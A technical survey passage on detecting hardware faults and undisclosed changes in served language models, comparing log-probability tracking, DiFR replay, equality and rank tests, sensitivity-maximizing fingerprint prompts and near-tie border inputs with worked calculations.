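Exact agreement between different types of GPU is harder to achieve. Cooper and colleagues rewrote the matrix multiplications so that the order of addition depends only on the size of the matrices. They avoided tensor cores and used instructions whose rounding follows a published standard. The outputs of these multiplications were then identical on three types of GPU. In tests of three models on four benchmarks, the generated text differed on only one problem, because of an attention kernel the researchers had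 not replaced.

With this approach, a test that never uses the tensor cores will miss a defect in them, even though the defect can still corrupt ordinary traffic that uses them. The test therefore has to run the same kernels as the service.

Exact matching also fails for outside testers, who control neither the batch nor the hardware. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 queries to several commercial services and compared the greedy replies with those of local copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The outputs never matched exactly, so this test would have flagged every provider.

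### The log probability of one token

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, got them from 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Log probabilities vary between requests, so their method compares averages.

The tester sends the prompt "x" ten times at one date and ten times at another, and asks for one output token each time. For each of the n tokens that appear in the lists, the tester averages the log probability over the first ten requests (āᵢ) and over the second ten (b̄ᵢ). The test statistic is the mean difference:

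S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

If the averages for two tokens move from −0.50 to −0.52 and from −1.20 to −1.15, then S = (0.02 + 0.05)/2 = 0.035. To judge whether that is large, the tester repeatedly splits the 20 requests at random into two groups of ten and recomputes S. The p-value is the share of these splits that give an S at least as large as the original.

Ten requests per group are too few for a fleet of 10,000 machines, where the p-value limit is 0.000005. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 requests into two groups of ten, and swapping the groups leaves S unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.00001. Eleven requests per group would be just enough.

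Chauvin and colleagues evaluated the method on TinyChange, a benchmark they built from five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It contains 58 altered versions of each model, made by fine-tuning, adding random noise to the weights or setting some weights to zero. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher S than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

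| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares generated text | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage over the algebra questions is cost. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten requests after a change takes ten hours. At the same prices, running a complete test every hour would still cost only about $2.80 a year.

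The method can detect a change as small as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. It is less able to detect changes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights and changes the model much less per step.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They used a threshold of 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, plus a minimum size. No provider confirmed a change, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The method can't tell a hardware fault from a software update. It would also miss a fault that was there from the start, because it compares a service only with its own past.

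### Token-by-token comparison with a reference

A tester who has the model's weights can replay a reply through a trusted copy, as Karvonen and colleagues do. Their Token-DiFR score measures how far each token in the reply falls short of the trusted copy's own choice. For sampled text, it relies on the way most serving programs sample. They add random noise gᵢ to each logit uᵢ and take the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce it. With temperature τ, the score is

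zᵢ = uᵢ + τ · gᵢ

score = z(trusted copy's token) − z(token in the reply)

Suppose the logits are 1.2 for "all" and 0.9 for "the", τ = 1, and the noise is 0.1 and 0.6, respectively. The totals are 1.3 and 1.5, so the trusted copy picks "the" if no other word has a higher total. A reply with "the" scores 0, and a reply with "all" scores 0.2. Under greedy decoding, the score is the gap between the logits, and the tester needs no seed.

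A single small score is weak evidence, so the tester caps extreme scores and averages over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with about a million tokens for each of nine setups. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they detected 4-bit quantization of the weights within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. An 8-bit KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The tester has to replay the tokens, but the provider does no extra work.

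They also simulated a software fault in which the sampler ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32. They detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the average score missed the top-2 version when the healthy runs came from a mix of GPU types. Scores that give more weight to rare, large deviations detected it.

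Deciding which runs count as healthy is partly a matter of judgement. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Hugging Face implementation differed from vLLM about as much as 8-bit cache storage did. Karvonen and colleagues judged this difference too large to count as harmless noise and left those runs out of the main analysis. Including them would have made small changes harder for the test to detect.

Activation-DiFR is more sensitive because it compares activations, which can differ even if the tokens match. Sending thousands of activations per token would be expensive, so the provider multiplies them by a random matrix to get a short list f of perhaps eight numbers. The tester does the same with the trusted copy's activations to get f̂, then computes

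d = ‖f − f̂‖

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens and 8-bit cache storage in Llama 3.1 8B from about four. The extra data averaged less than half a byte per token on matching hardware. Reaching an AUC of 0.999 took 7.25 bytes per token when Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on an A100 and the trusted copy ran on an H200. The provider has to modify its software to send the projected values, and these can't reveal a fault in the sampler because it runs after the model computes its logits.

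### Tests on text alone

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use only generated text. They sample replies from a reference model and from the service, and count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Their statistic is the Maximum Mean Discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (mean matches within reference) + (mean matches within service) − 2 × (mean matches between them)

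If two replies from the same source match at 20 positions on average, and two from different sources match at 17, the statistic is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. The statistic should be close to zero if both sources run the same model.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia, replies of up to 50 tokens and a false-alarm rate of 5%. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. The test was much weaker at telling float16 from full precision. They also tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at less than $1 each, and flagged 11. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce only one or two flags by chance, so most of the differences were probably real, though not necessarily all harmful.

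Cai and colleagues got worse results with this test. On smaller models, it detected the switch to 8-bit weights less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, the rate at which it flags healthy models. On larger models, the detection rate fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the replies came from the 8-bit version. A service with one faulty server in five could pass the test for the same reason, so an operator should send test prompts to each machine separately.

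The rank-based uniformity test needs only one reply per prompt from the service. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare that reply with 100 replies from a local reference model. They score each reply by how high its tokens stand in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, averaging the logarithms of the ranks. Then they compute r, the share of reference replies that score lower. If the service runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With n prompts and the values of r in ascending order, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the deviation from an even spread:

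ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Each test used 100 prompts, with 100 calls to the service and 10,000 local replies of up to 30 tokens. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies that came from a quantized model and averaged the test's power over all shares from 0 to 100%. For 4-bit models, the average power was 39% for Gemma, 59% for Mistral and 64% for Llama. For 8-bit models, it was 13% for Llama and 4.9% for both Gemma and Mistral. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would have an average power of 5%, so the method detected essentially nothing for 8-bit Gemma and Mistral.

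Zhu and colleagues also compared healthy models on two types of GPU, an A100 and an A6000. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, their test raised alarms in 5.8–9.4% of trials and the MMD test in 8.4–14.2%. Even the smaller excess would matter to an operator who tests thousands of machines. The MMD test was also sensitive to formatting. One provider left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted the text by one character and triggered an alarm every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

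### Why one bad weight can escape these tests

None of these experiments injected a bit flip.

| Method | What the tester needs | Changes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | Log probabilities of one output token | Fine-tuning, random noise, removed weights |
| Token-DiFR | The weights, the reply and, for sampled text, the seed | Quantization, wrong seed or temperature, sampling bugs |
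| Activation-DiFR | The weights and compressed activations | Quantization |
| Model Equality Testing | Many sampled replies from both sources | Quantization, watermarks, fine-tuning, other models |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The weights and one reply per prompt | Quantization, hidden instructions, fine-tuning, other models |

Most of these changes affect a large part of the model. Even the smallest removal in TinyChange takes out about one weight in a thousand, or some eight million in a model with eight billion, while a bit flip in memory changes only one weight.

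Chauvin and colleagues use the L2 distance between two models, the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes, as a rough guide to how hard a change is to detect. It is a poor guide for a single bad weight, because the damage depends on the activation that the weight multiplies, as Liu and Chen found. Suppose a layer computes one output by multiplying four weights by the activations 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 6 and adding the products. All the changes below have an L2 distance of 0.1:

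| Change | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| All four weights move by 0.05, up or down | between 0.285 and 0.315 |
| One of the first three weights moves by 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The fourth weight moves by 0.1 | 0.6 |

A diffuse change always affects the weight that multiplies the large activation, so its effect is predictable. A single bad weight has an effect that is either much smaller or about twice as large. The smaller effect may disappear entirely, because bfloat16 numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart and rounding can remove a difference of 0.01.

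Chauvin and colleagues report that sixteen steps of fine-tuning moved a small Qwen model by a distance of 0.00013. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of a single bfloat16 weight of 0.02 changes that weight by almost as much, 0.00012. Their method detects even less fine-tuning, but the flip would probably have no visible effect on most prompts.

Averaging can also hide a sparse fault. If a bad weight causes a score of 10 at one token in 10,000, it raises the mean by only 0.001, and capping extreme scores reduces that further. Karvonen and colleagues found that a looser cap worked better for rare sampling bugs. A tester looking for a bad weight should probably examine the largest scores as well as the mean.

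The choice of prompt may matter much more for a single bad weight than for a diffuse change. On TinyChange, AUC differed by only about 1% between the shortest and longest of 16 prompts, so Chauvin and colleagues had good reason to use the shortest, "x". But that prompt uses very few of the embedding layer's vectors. If the fault is in the vector for "Paris", sending "x" repeatedly won't trigger it, unless the output head shares the embedding weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the prompt also leaves most experts unused. Even a fault in a weight that the prompt does use may change the scores too little to stand out from the noise. The method B3IT uses inputs for which the top tokens are nearly tied, so that such a small change can alter which token the model outputs.

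## Inputs built to make the output sensitive to the weights

A tester who has the weights can calculate how strongly each one affects the output for a given input, then search for inputs that make this effect large. Researchers first did this with image classifiers, mainly to catch deliberate tampering, and later adapted it to language models.

### From a weight change to an output change

Write f(W, x) for the output of a model with weights W on input x, for example its logits. If a fault changes the weights by a small amount δ, then

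f(W + δ, x) ≈ f(W, x) + J(x) δ

J(x), the derivative of the output with respect to the weights, is a table with one row per output and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. The tester can't choose the fault, but can change J by choosing the input x.

Since δ is unknown, the tester usually maximizes the overall size of J, written ‖J(x)‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the entries of δ are random and independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the average squared change in the output is

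E‖J(x)δ‖² = σ² ‖J(x)‖²

A large J is therefore the right target when the faults are random changes spread over all the weights. If a fault corrupts a single weight, only that weight's column of J matters.

Take a model with two weights and the output y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its derivative is J(x) = (x₁, x₂). The last three columns show how much y changes:

| Input x | ‖J(x)‖ | w₁ rises by 0.1 | w₂ rises by 0.1 | w₁ rises and w₂ falls by 0.1 |
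|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3.00 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| (0, 2) | 2.00 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The input (3, 0) has the largest J and best reveals a fault in w₁, but it misses every fault in w₂, however large. The input (2, 2) reveals either fault alone but misses the combination, because their effects cancel. No single input reveals all three changes, but (3, 0) and (0, 2) do so together.

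In a deeper network, each entry of J is a product. If a weight w multiplies an activation a and adds the result to a sum u, then

∂f/∂w = a · ∂f/∂u

The factor a is zero if the input doesn't trigger the fault, and ∂f/∂u is small if later layers mask the error. An input with a large J therefore has to both trigger faults and carry the errors to the output.

### Why a high exponent bit breaks the approximation

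The approximation omits terms in δ² and higher powers of δ. These terms hardly matter when flipping the lowest mantissa bit of a float16 weight of 0.5, which changes it by about 0.0005. They can be large when flipping the top exponent bit, which changes the same weight to 32,768.

Suppose the model computes a probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−wx)), with w = 0.5 and x = 1. Then p is 0.62, and its slope with respect to w is 0.235. The exponent flip raises w by 32,767.5, so the approximation predicts that p will rise by 0.235 × 32,767.5, or about 7,700. But a probability can't exceed 1, so the real rise is 0.38.

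The approximation can also be far too low. For the same w and x, a neuron that computes relu(wx − 1) has zero output and zero slope, so the approximation predicts that no fault in w has any effect. But the exponent flip changes the output to 32,767.

For a flip this large, J is a poor guide to the best input, but the tester probably doesn't need a specially built one. Many ordinary prompts should produce an enormous error, because the damaged layer's output changes by exactly the activation times the weight change. Sensitive inputs are more useful for small faults that ordinary prompts miss, though these faults also tend to do the least harm. A flip in the lowest exponent bit, which doubles or halves a weight, falls between these two cases.

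### The first methods, for image classifiers

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, wanted cloud customers to be able to check that a provider was still running the model they had uploaded. Their test images, called Sensitive-Samples, come from this search:

maximize ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖², with every pixel in its valid range and ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

Here x₀ is a natural image and ε limits how far the test image may differ from it. The algorithm starts at x₀ and repeatedly adjusts every pixel in the direction that increases the derivative. It clips pixels that leave the valid range and stops after 1,000 steps or when the image has changed too much. He et al. counted only the weights of the last layer because every attack they knew of changes that layer, whereas hardware faults can occur in any layer.

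If a neuron's activation is zero, the output's derivative with respect to every weight that multiplies that activation is also zero. He et al. therefore build a set of images by repeatedly adding the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In a face-recognition model, ten images activated 80.5% of the 4,096 tracked neurons.

They then compared the predicted labels of the original and altered models. When an attacker had retrained part of the face model to misidentify anyone wearing a certain trigger, one image was enough to detect the change in 94.1% of trials, and two were enough in 99.8%. If the model returned its top three labels instead of one, a single image was always enough. Compressing the weights of a model for small photographs from 32 bits to 8 was harder to detect. One image was enough half the time, and ten were enough in 99.96% of trials.

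Their experiment closest to a hardware fault added random noise to a small share of a network's weights. With 1% of the weights altered, the method detected over 95% of the changes. However, the network had only one layer, so no later layer could mask an error.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs*, replaced the size of the derivative with a yes-or-no criterion. A test covers a parameter (a weight or a bias, which is a number that a neuron adds to its sum) if the derivative of the output with respect to it isn't zero. For a set of tests,

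coverage = parameters covered by at least one test / all parameters

This is stricter than covering every neuron. Two connected neurons may each be active in some test but never in the same one, and then no test reveals a fault in the weight between them.

The algorithm first picks training images, each time taking the one that covers the most new parameters. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, 20 images covered 82% of the parameters. Using 10,000 images raised coverage only to 86%, and the whole training set still left about 8% uncovered. When real images stop helping, the algorithm makes artificial ones. It starts with blank images and adjusts them until the part of the network made up of uncovered parameters classifies them correctly. Thirty tests from the combined method covered 92% of the parameters, compared with 84% for thirty training images.

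Luo and colleagues also tested an attack that changes one parameter by a large amount, which is much closer to a bit flip than retraining is. Fifty tests detected 95.7% of these changes in the CIFAR-10 model, while fifty tests chosen to cover neurons detected 82.8%. However, the attack changes a bias, and a fault in a bias is easier to trigger than one in a weight because biases aren't multiplied by activations.

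The yes-or-no criterion suits relu networks, where many derivatives are exactly zero. Dense language models mostly use smoother activation functions, so on a single prompt nearly every weight outside the embedding has a nonzero, though possibly tiny, derivative. Coverage would be close to 100%, and the tester would learn almost nothing from it. Counting only derivatives above a minimum size would help, but someone has to choose that minimum.

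Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, reduced the test to a single image. Their method is for chips that store weights as electrical conductances. It adjusts an image until the healthy network's class scores have a mean μ of 0 and a standard deviation σ of 1, for example by minimizing

μ² + (1 − σ)²

The tester then runs the image on the chip and measures how far the scores have moved from a standard normal distribution:

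D = log(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

If a fault moves the mean to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 1.1, D rises from zero to about 0.015. The experiments used thresholds of 0.0001 or lower.

The method detected every case of random weight noise tested on six ImageNet classifiers, with 1,000 simulated chips per noise level. In most of the models, it also detected every case of random bit flips when at least 0.05% of the bits were wrong, but it missed some cases at lower rates. ResNet-18 has 11.7 million 8-bit parameters, so 0.05% is about 47,000 flipped bits, and the experiment provides little evidence about detecting a single flip.

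This objective does not favor a large J. Ahmed and Tahoori found that their image was more sensitive to noise than ordinary images, but they did not optimize for that. The score D also depends only on the mean and the spread, so a fault that swapped two classes' scores could change the answer and leave D at zero.

### What changes when the input is text

A search can improve an image in small steps because slightly changing its pixels still gives a valid image. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted this way. But the layers after the embedding can run on any vector, so the search can optimize vectors first and then replace each one with the nearest real token. The output may be less sensitive to the weights after this replacement.

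Another approach is to substitute one token at a time. Suppose the prompt contains token a at some position, with embedding e_a, and g is the gradient of the objective with respect to that embedding. Replacing a with token b changes the objective by about

(e_b − e_a) · g

With e_a = (1, 0) and g = (0.5, 2), swapping in a token at (0, 1) has an estimated gain of 1.5, and swapping in a token at (2, 0) has an estimated gain of 0.5. These estimates can be badly wrong because a swap is not a small step, so the search tries the swaps with the highest estimates in the real model and keeps the best.

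An operator could avoid the problem by giving the model the vectors directly. But that bypasses the embedding layer, so the test would miss any fault there.

Even a fault-free language model gives varying replies under sampling, so a single recorded answer isn't enough to check against. J also has a column for each of the model's billions of weights. Increasing its magnitude by gradient ascent requires second derivatives, which take much more time and memory to compute than an ordinary gradient.

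### Making the final vector long

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF* (short for Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting), avoid the second derivative by looking only at the head. The head computes the logit of token i from the final vector h as

uᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼ

The derivative of uᵢ with respect to Wᵢⱼ is hⱼ, and the same squares appear once for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The size of the whole derivative is therefore

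‖∂u/∂W‖ = √V · ‖h‖

Lengthening the vector h makes the logits more sensitive to the head's weights, and the search can do this using only an ordinary gradient. Finding one prompt for Llama 3 8B took five minutes, compared with 17 minutes when the search used the derivatives of all layers.

Many current models apply RMSNorm just before the head, which complicates this. Apart from the effect of its learned constants, RMSNorm gives every vector of n numbers the same length, √n. If the tester measures h after this step, an input can increase its length only through the learned constants. If the tester measures h before RMSNorm, its length can grow, but the formula is no longer exact.

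To extend the argument to the rest of the model, Bai and colleagues prove that the sensitivities of any two layers stay within constant factors of each other, provided that no layer blocks the signal. These factors multiply from layer to layer, so if each layer contributed a factor between ½ and 2, the ratio between the sensitivities of two layers 30 layers apart could lie anywhere from about a billionth to a billion. Their measurements on Qwen2.5-0.5B are better evidence, showing that the sensitivity of the last few layers and that of the whole model rose together during the search.

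To handle sampling, the method records the 50 most likely first tokens for each prompt and raises an alarm if a suspect model's first token isn't among them. A healthy model that samples only from its top 50 tokens should never trigger the alarm.

Bai and colleagues generate 2,500 candidate prompts, keep the 500 most sensitive and choose a varied set from those. They pick the first at random, then repeatedly add the prompt whose h is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. The two-weight example, where the input plays the role of h, shows why this helps. Starting from (3, 0), the rule would pick (0, 2) over (2, 2), and (3, 0) and (0, 2) together reveal all three changes in the table. In a test on Qwen2.5-0.5B with a backdoor in its last three layers, choosing two prompts this way instead of at random raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 88.2%.

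### Making the entropy steep

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF* (Regularized Entropy-Sensitive Fingerprinting), start from the probabilities of the next token. A standard measure of how far a weight change δ moves them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for small δ is about

½ δᵀ F δ

F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how the probabilities respond to the weights. It has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to compute. They therefore use the entropy, a single number that measures how widely the probability is spread over the tokens:

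H(x) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

If the entropy changes steeply with the weights, F must be large, because the sum of its diagonal entries satisfies

trace(F) ≥ ‖∇H(x)‖² / (log V)²

where ∇H is the derivative of the entropy with respect to the weights. The search maximizes

‖∇H(x)‖ − λH(x)

The λ term reduces false alarms by favouring low-entropy prompts, on which a healthy model nearly always gives the same token. After full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B on poisoned data, one prompt found using both terms detected the change in 89.4% of trials. The rate fell to 64.3% when the search used only the steepness term and to 42.9% when it used only the low-entropy term.

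The gradient of the entropy is a poor guide to the output's sensitivity when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose the two tokens share all the probability, p and 1 − p, and their logits differ by g. As g changes, the probability changes at a rate of p(1 − p) and the entropy at a rate of g · p(1 − p), ignoring the sign. Near a tie, g is close to 0, so the entropy barely changes even though the probability is changing at close to its fastest rate.

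| Gap g | Probabilities | Rate for the probability | Rate for the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.993 and 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.03 |

Token probabilities change fastest at an exact tie, but entropy peaks there, so its slope is zero. The search therefore selects prompts with a moderately clear favourite instead. This may suit sampled output, but the output of greedy decoding is easiest to change at a tie. For image classifiers, *SDBF* reports that methods based on decision boundaries detect changes clearly better than those based on gradients.

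A false-alarm guarantee in the paper also fails when the top tokens are almost equally likely. Hu and colleagues state that a healthy model departs from its most likely token with probability at most H/log V, where H is the entropy of the token distribution and V is the vocabulary size. For two equally likely tokens in a vocabulary of 150,000, this bound is 6%, but the true probability is 50%. The weaker bound H holds (69% here), so low entropy still limits these departures, though by less than the paper claims.

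The search starts with 20 random tokens, adjusts their vectors for 500 steps, then substitutes tokens for 200 steps using the Greedy Coordinate Gradient algorithm. Because the objective contains a gradient, maximizing it requires second derivatives. Generating 100 prompts for a seven-billion-parameter model took about eight hours on two GPUs.

Hu and colleagues test a suspect model by sending each prompt up to 100 times and applying two checks. One looks for unrecorded tokens, which the healthy model almost never produces. If these tokens have a combined probability of 0.001, a healthy model has only about a 1% chance of producing one in its first 11 replies, so the test raises an alarm if one appears that early.

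The other check compares how often each token appears with the healthy probabilities, while allowing for a different temperature. Changing the temperature raises all the probabilities to the same power β and rescales them to add up to 1. With β = 2, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Observed shares of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 don't fit any temperature, because a temperature change never reverses the order. Once it has 30 replies, the test finds the best-fitting β and computes

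χ² = Σᵢ (nᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of times token i appeared and eᵢ is the expected number. It raises an alarm if χ² is too large.

*DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed the replies of 41 models slightly more, on average, than switching to another model of the same family did. Operators who test their own machines can avoid this variation by fixing the temperature.

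### What the detection rates leave open

Both methods were tested on the same five dense models: Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across these models for a single prompt, which ESF sends once and RESF sends up to 100 times.

| Change to the model | ESF | RESF |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 72–100% | 75–88% |
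| Fine-tuning of the last three layers | 46–95% | 50–73% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 56–80% | 32–64% |
| 4-bit quantization | 56–81% | 62–86% |
| 8-bit quantization | 43–66% | 38–82% |
| Replacement with another of the five models | 67–100% | 64–93% |

Both teams also fine-tuned models on data that contained a backdoor, with similar results. With five prompts, every detection rate was above 96%.

Some of the figures for five prompts are hard to explain. Bai and colleagues raise an alarm if any one prompt triggers it, so adding prompts can't reduce false alarms. Yet when a healthy model sampled from its top 100 tokens instead of its top 50, they report false alarms in 11.2% of tests with one prompt and 2.8% with five. RESF's false-alarm rates also fall with more prompts.

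Neither team flipped a bit, and all the changes they tested affect many weights. The mathematics behind both methods also assumes a small change, and for ESF it assumes a random one spread evenly over all the weights, as in the average-change formula for J. For any particular change, J sets only an upper limit on how far the output moves. With the input (3, 0), for example, J is large but a fault in w₂ has no effect, so the proof in the ESF paper is wrong to use this limit as a lower limit.

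The top-50 list can also miss a single bad weight, because the fault can reorder the 50 tokens without ever producing one from outside the list. An operator who has the weights could use the same prompts and compare logits instead, which should reveal smaller faults. The experiments by He and colleagues with extra labels also suggest this, though nobody appears to have tried it with bit flips in a language model.

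The optimized prompts don't resemble ordinary text. When Bai and colleagues added a term to make theirs more natural, a single prompt detected only 27.6% of changes, and five detected 93.4%. More generally, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that making test inputs more sensitive also makes them statistically easier to tell from ordinary ones. They tested this on image classifiers.

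### A corrupted embedding row for a rare token

The embedding layer is a table with one row per token, and the model reads only the rows for the tokens in its context. If a token is absent, the derivative of the output with respect to its row is exactly zero, with no approximation error, because the output stays the same even if every number in the row is wrong.

Sensitive prompts are not especially likely to include the damaged row. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, five prompts of 20 tokens read at most 100 rows, or less than 0.1% of the table. Even the 100 prompts that Hu and colleagues made for each model could read at most 1.3% of it. The objective also doesn't steer the search toward missing tokens, because it measures sensitivity to the weights as a whole and one more row hardly affects it.

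Ordinary text isn't a reliable substitute for crafted inputs. Some tokens are so rare that a model never fully learns them in training. *UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses these under-trained tokens to identify models.

The remedy is to list the tokens systematically, since 150 prompts of 1,000 tokens each can cover the entire vocabulary. One prefill pass gives the logits after every position. The best place to compare them is directly after the token being tested, where the wrong vector enters the residual stream at that position. Comparing only the last position would be much weaker, because attention may have given the rare token almost no weight.

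In some models, the head uses the same table as the embedding layer. A wrong number in the row for token r then also changes the logit of r on every prompt, even those without r. If the number is off by Δ and multiplies hⱼ, the logit changes by Δ · hⱼ. A rare token's logit is normally far below the highest one, so a small fault doesn't change the output under greedy decoding. A flip in the top exponent bit may make the rare token appear in replies to unrelated prompts, but only when hⱼ has the sign that raises its logit.

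### An expert that the router never selects

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the output is a weighted sum over the selected experts only:

y = Σ gₑ · Eₑ(x), summed over the selected experts e

Here Eₑ(x) is the output of expert e and gₑ is the weight the router gives it. If the router doesn't select an expert, the derivative with respect to each of that expert's weights is zero, as it is for an unused embedding row. Both language-model methods were tested only on dense models, so their results don't cover this case.

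A few prompts may not reach every expert, because routers don't choose experts at random. Most experts stayed idle in Huang and colleagues' tests. If a layer had 16 experts and sent each token to two of them at random, a 20-token prompt would miss a given expert only 7% of the time, since (14/16)²⁰ ≈ 0.07.

Maximizing J doesn't solve the problem, because the router either selects an expert or doesn't. Suppose its scores for three experts are 2.0, 1.8 and −1.0, and it selects the top two. Raising the third score to 1.7 still leaves the derivative for that expert's weights at zero, so the search can't detect the progress. A tester first has to substitute tokens until the third score passes 1.8, and can then search for inputs that make the output sensitive to that expert's weights. Luo and colleagues similarly made artificial images for the parameters that no training image had covered.

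If the search fails, the tester doesn't know whether the expert is unreachable or just hard to reach. A fault in an unreachable expert harms nobody unless the routing changes, which could happen through later fine-tuning or a second fault in the router. The tester can use records of which experts real requests have used to decide which ones to test first, but these records don't justify skipping the others, because the next user may send a new kind of text.

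## Inputs at which two next tokens are nearly tied

Under greedy decoding, a fault that shifts a logit by 0.01 usually doesn't change the output, because the top token leads by much more than that. If the top two tokens have almost the same logit, the same fault can change which one the model outputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls inputs that produce these near-ties Border Inputs, and uses them to detect changes in models behind commercial services when only the text of the reply is visible.

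### A shift of 0.01 at different temperatures

Suppose two tokens share all the probability and the first leads by a logit gap g. At temperature τ, its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/τ))

Now a fault raises the first token's logit by 0.01. The table shows its probability before and after the fault:

| Temperature | Exact tie | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → 0.5025 | 0.8808 → 0.8818 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 → 0.731 | 1.0000 → 1.0000 |
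| 0.001 | 0.5 → 0.99995 | 1.0000 → 1.0000 |

Softmax divides the logits by the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.001, the shift of 0.01 has the same effect as a shift of 10 at a temperature of 1. But if the top two logits differ by 2, a low temperature makes the fault harder to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, the second token has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷ with or without the fault, so every reply is the same.

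### The signal-to-noise ratio

Lowering the temperature magnifies the fault, but it also changes how much the replies vary by chance. Chauvin and colleagues combine the two effects in one expression. Write h for the direction of the weight change, J_z for the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and p for the list of token probabilities. Then

SNR² = (1/τ²) · hᵀ J_zᵀ Σ J_z h, where Σ = diag(p) − p pᵀ

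The product J_z h gives the rate at which each logit changes as the weights change. The rest of the formula takes the variance of those rates, weighting each token by its probability, and divides it by τ². If all the logits rise at the same rate, the variance is zero and softmax gives the same probabilities as before.

With only two tokens, let a be the speed at which the difference between their logits changes. The expression reduces to

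SNR² = p(1 − p) · a² / τ²

From this, a tester can estimate how many replies a test needs. If the fault shifts the logit difference by δ, and the tester accepts 5% false alarms and 5% misses, the number is about

n = 10.8 · τ² / (p(1 − p) · δ²)

This assumes that the tester knows the healthy probabilities exactly. For δ = 0.01, it gives:

| Temperature | Replies needed, exact tie | Replies needed, gap of 2 |
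|---|---|---|
| 1 | 433,000 | 1.03 million |
| 0.1 | 4,330 | about 500 billion |
| 0.01 | 43 | more than anyone could collect |

The main theorem describes what happens as the temperature approaches zero. If a single token has the highest logit, SNR² goes to zero and small changes become undetectable. If two or more tokens share the highest logit, SNR² grows without limit, provided the change moves the tied logits by different amounts. With two tied tokens, this means that a is not zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove that the condition holds for almost every direction h, so a random change spread over all the weights meets it with probability one.

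Most near-ties are not exact, and for these the lowest temperature isn't always best. With a small logit gap g, the two-token expression peaks at a temperature of about g/2.4 and falls to zero as the temperature drops further. But the formula covers only small shifts. A fault that moves the logit difference by more than g toward the lower-ranked token reverses the order, and greedy decoding then shows the change in a single reply.

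### The B3IT procedure

The method built on this theory is B3IT, short for Black-Box Border Input Tracking. It has four steps:

1. The tester sends many short random inputs, three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows, and asks for one output token.
2. The tester keeps the inputs that gave more than one answer and stops when there are enough of them.
3. The tester sends each of these inputs many more times and records how often each answer appears.
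4. Later, the tester sends the same inputs a few times again and compares the answers with the record.

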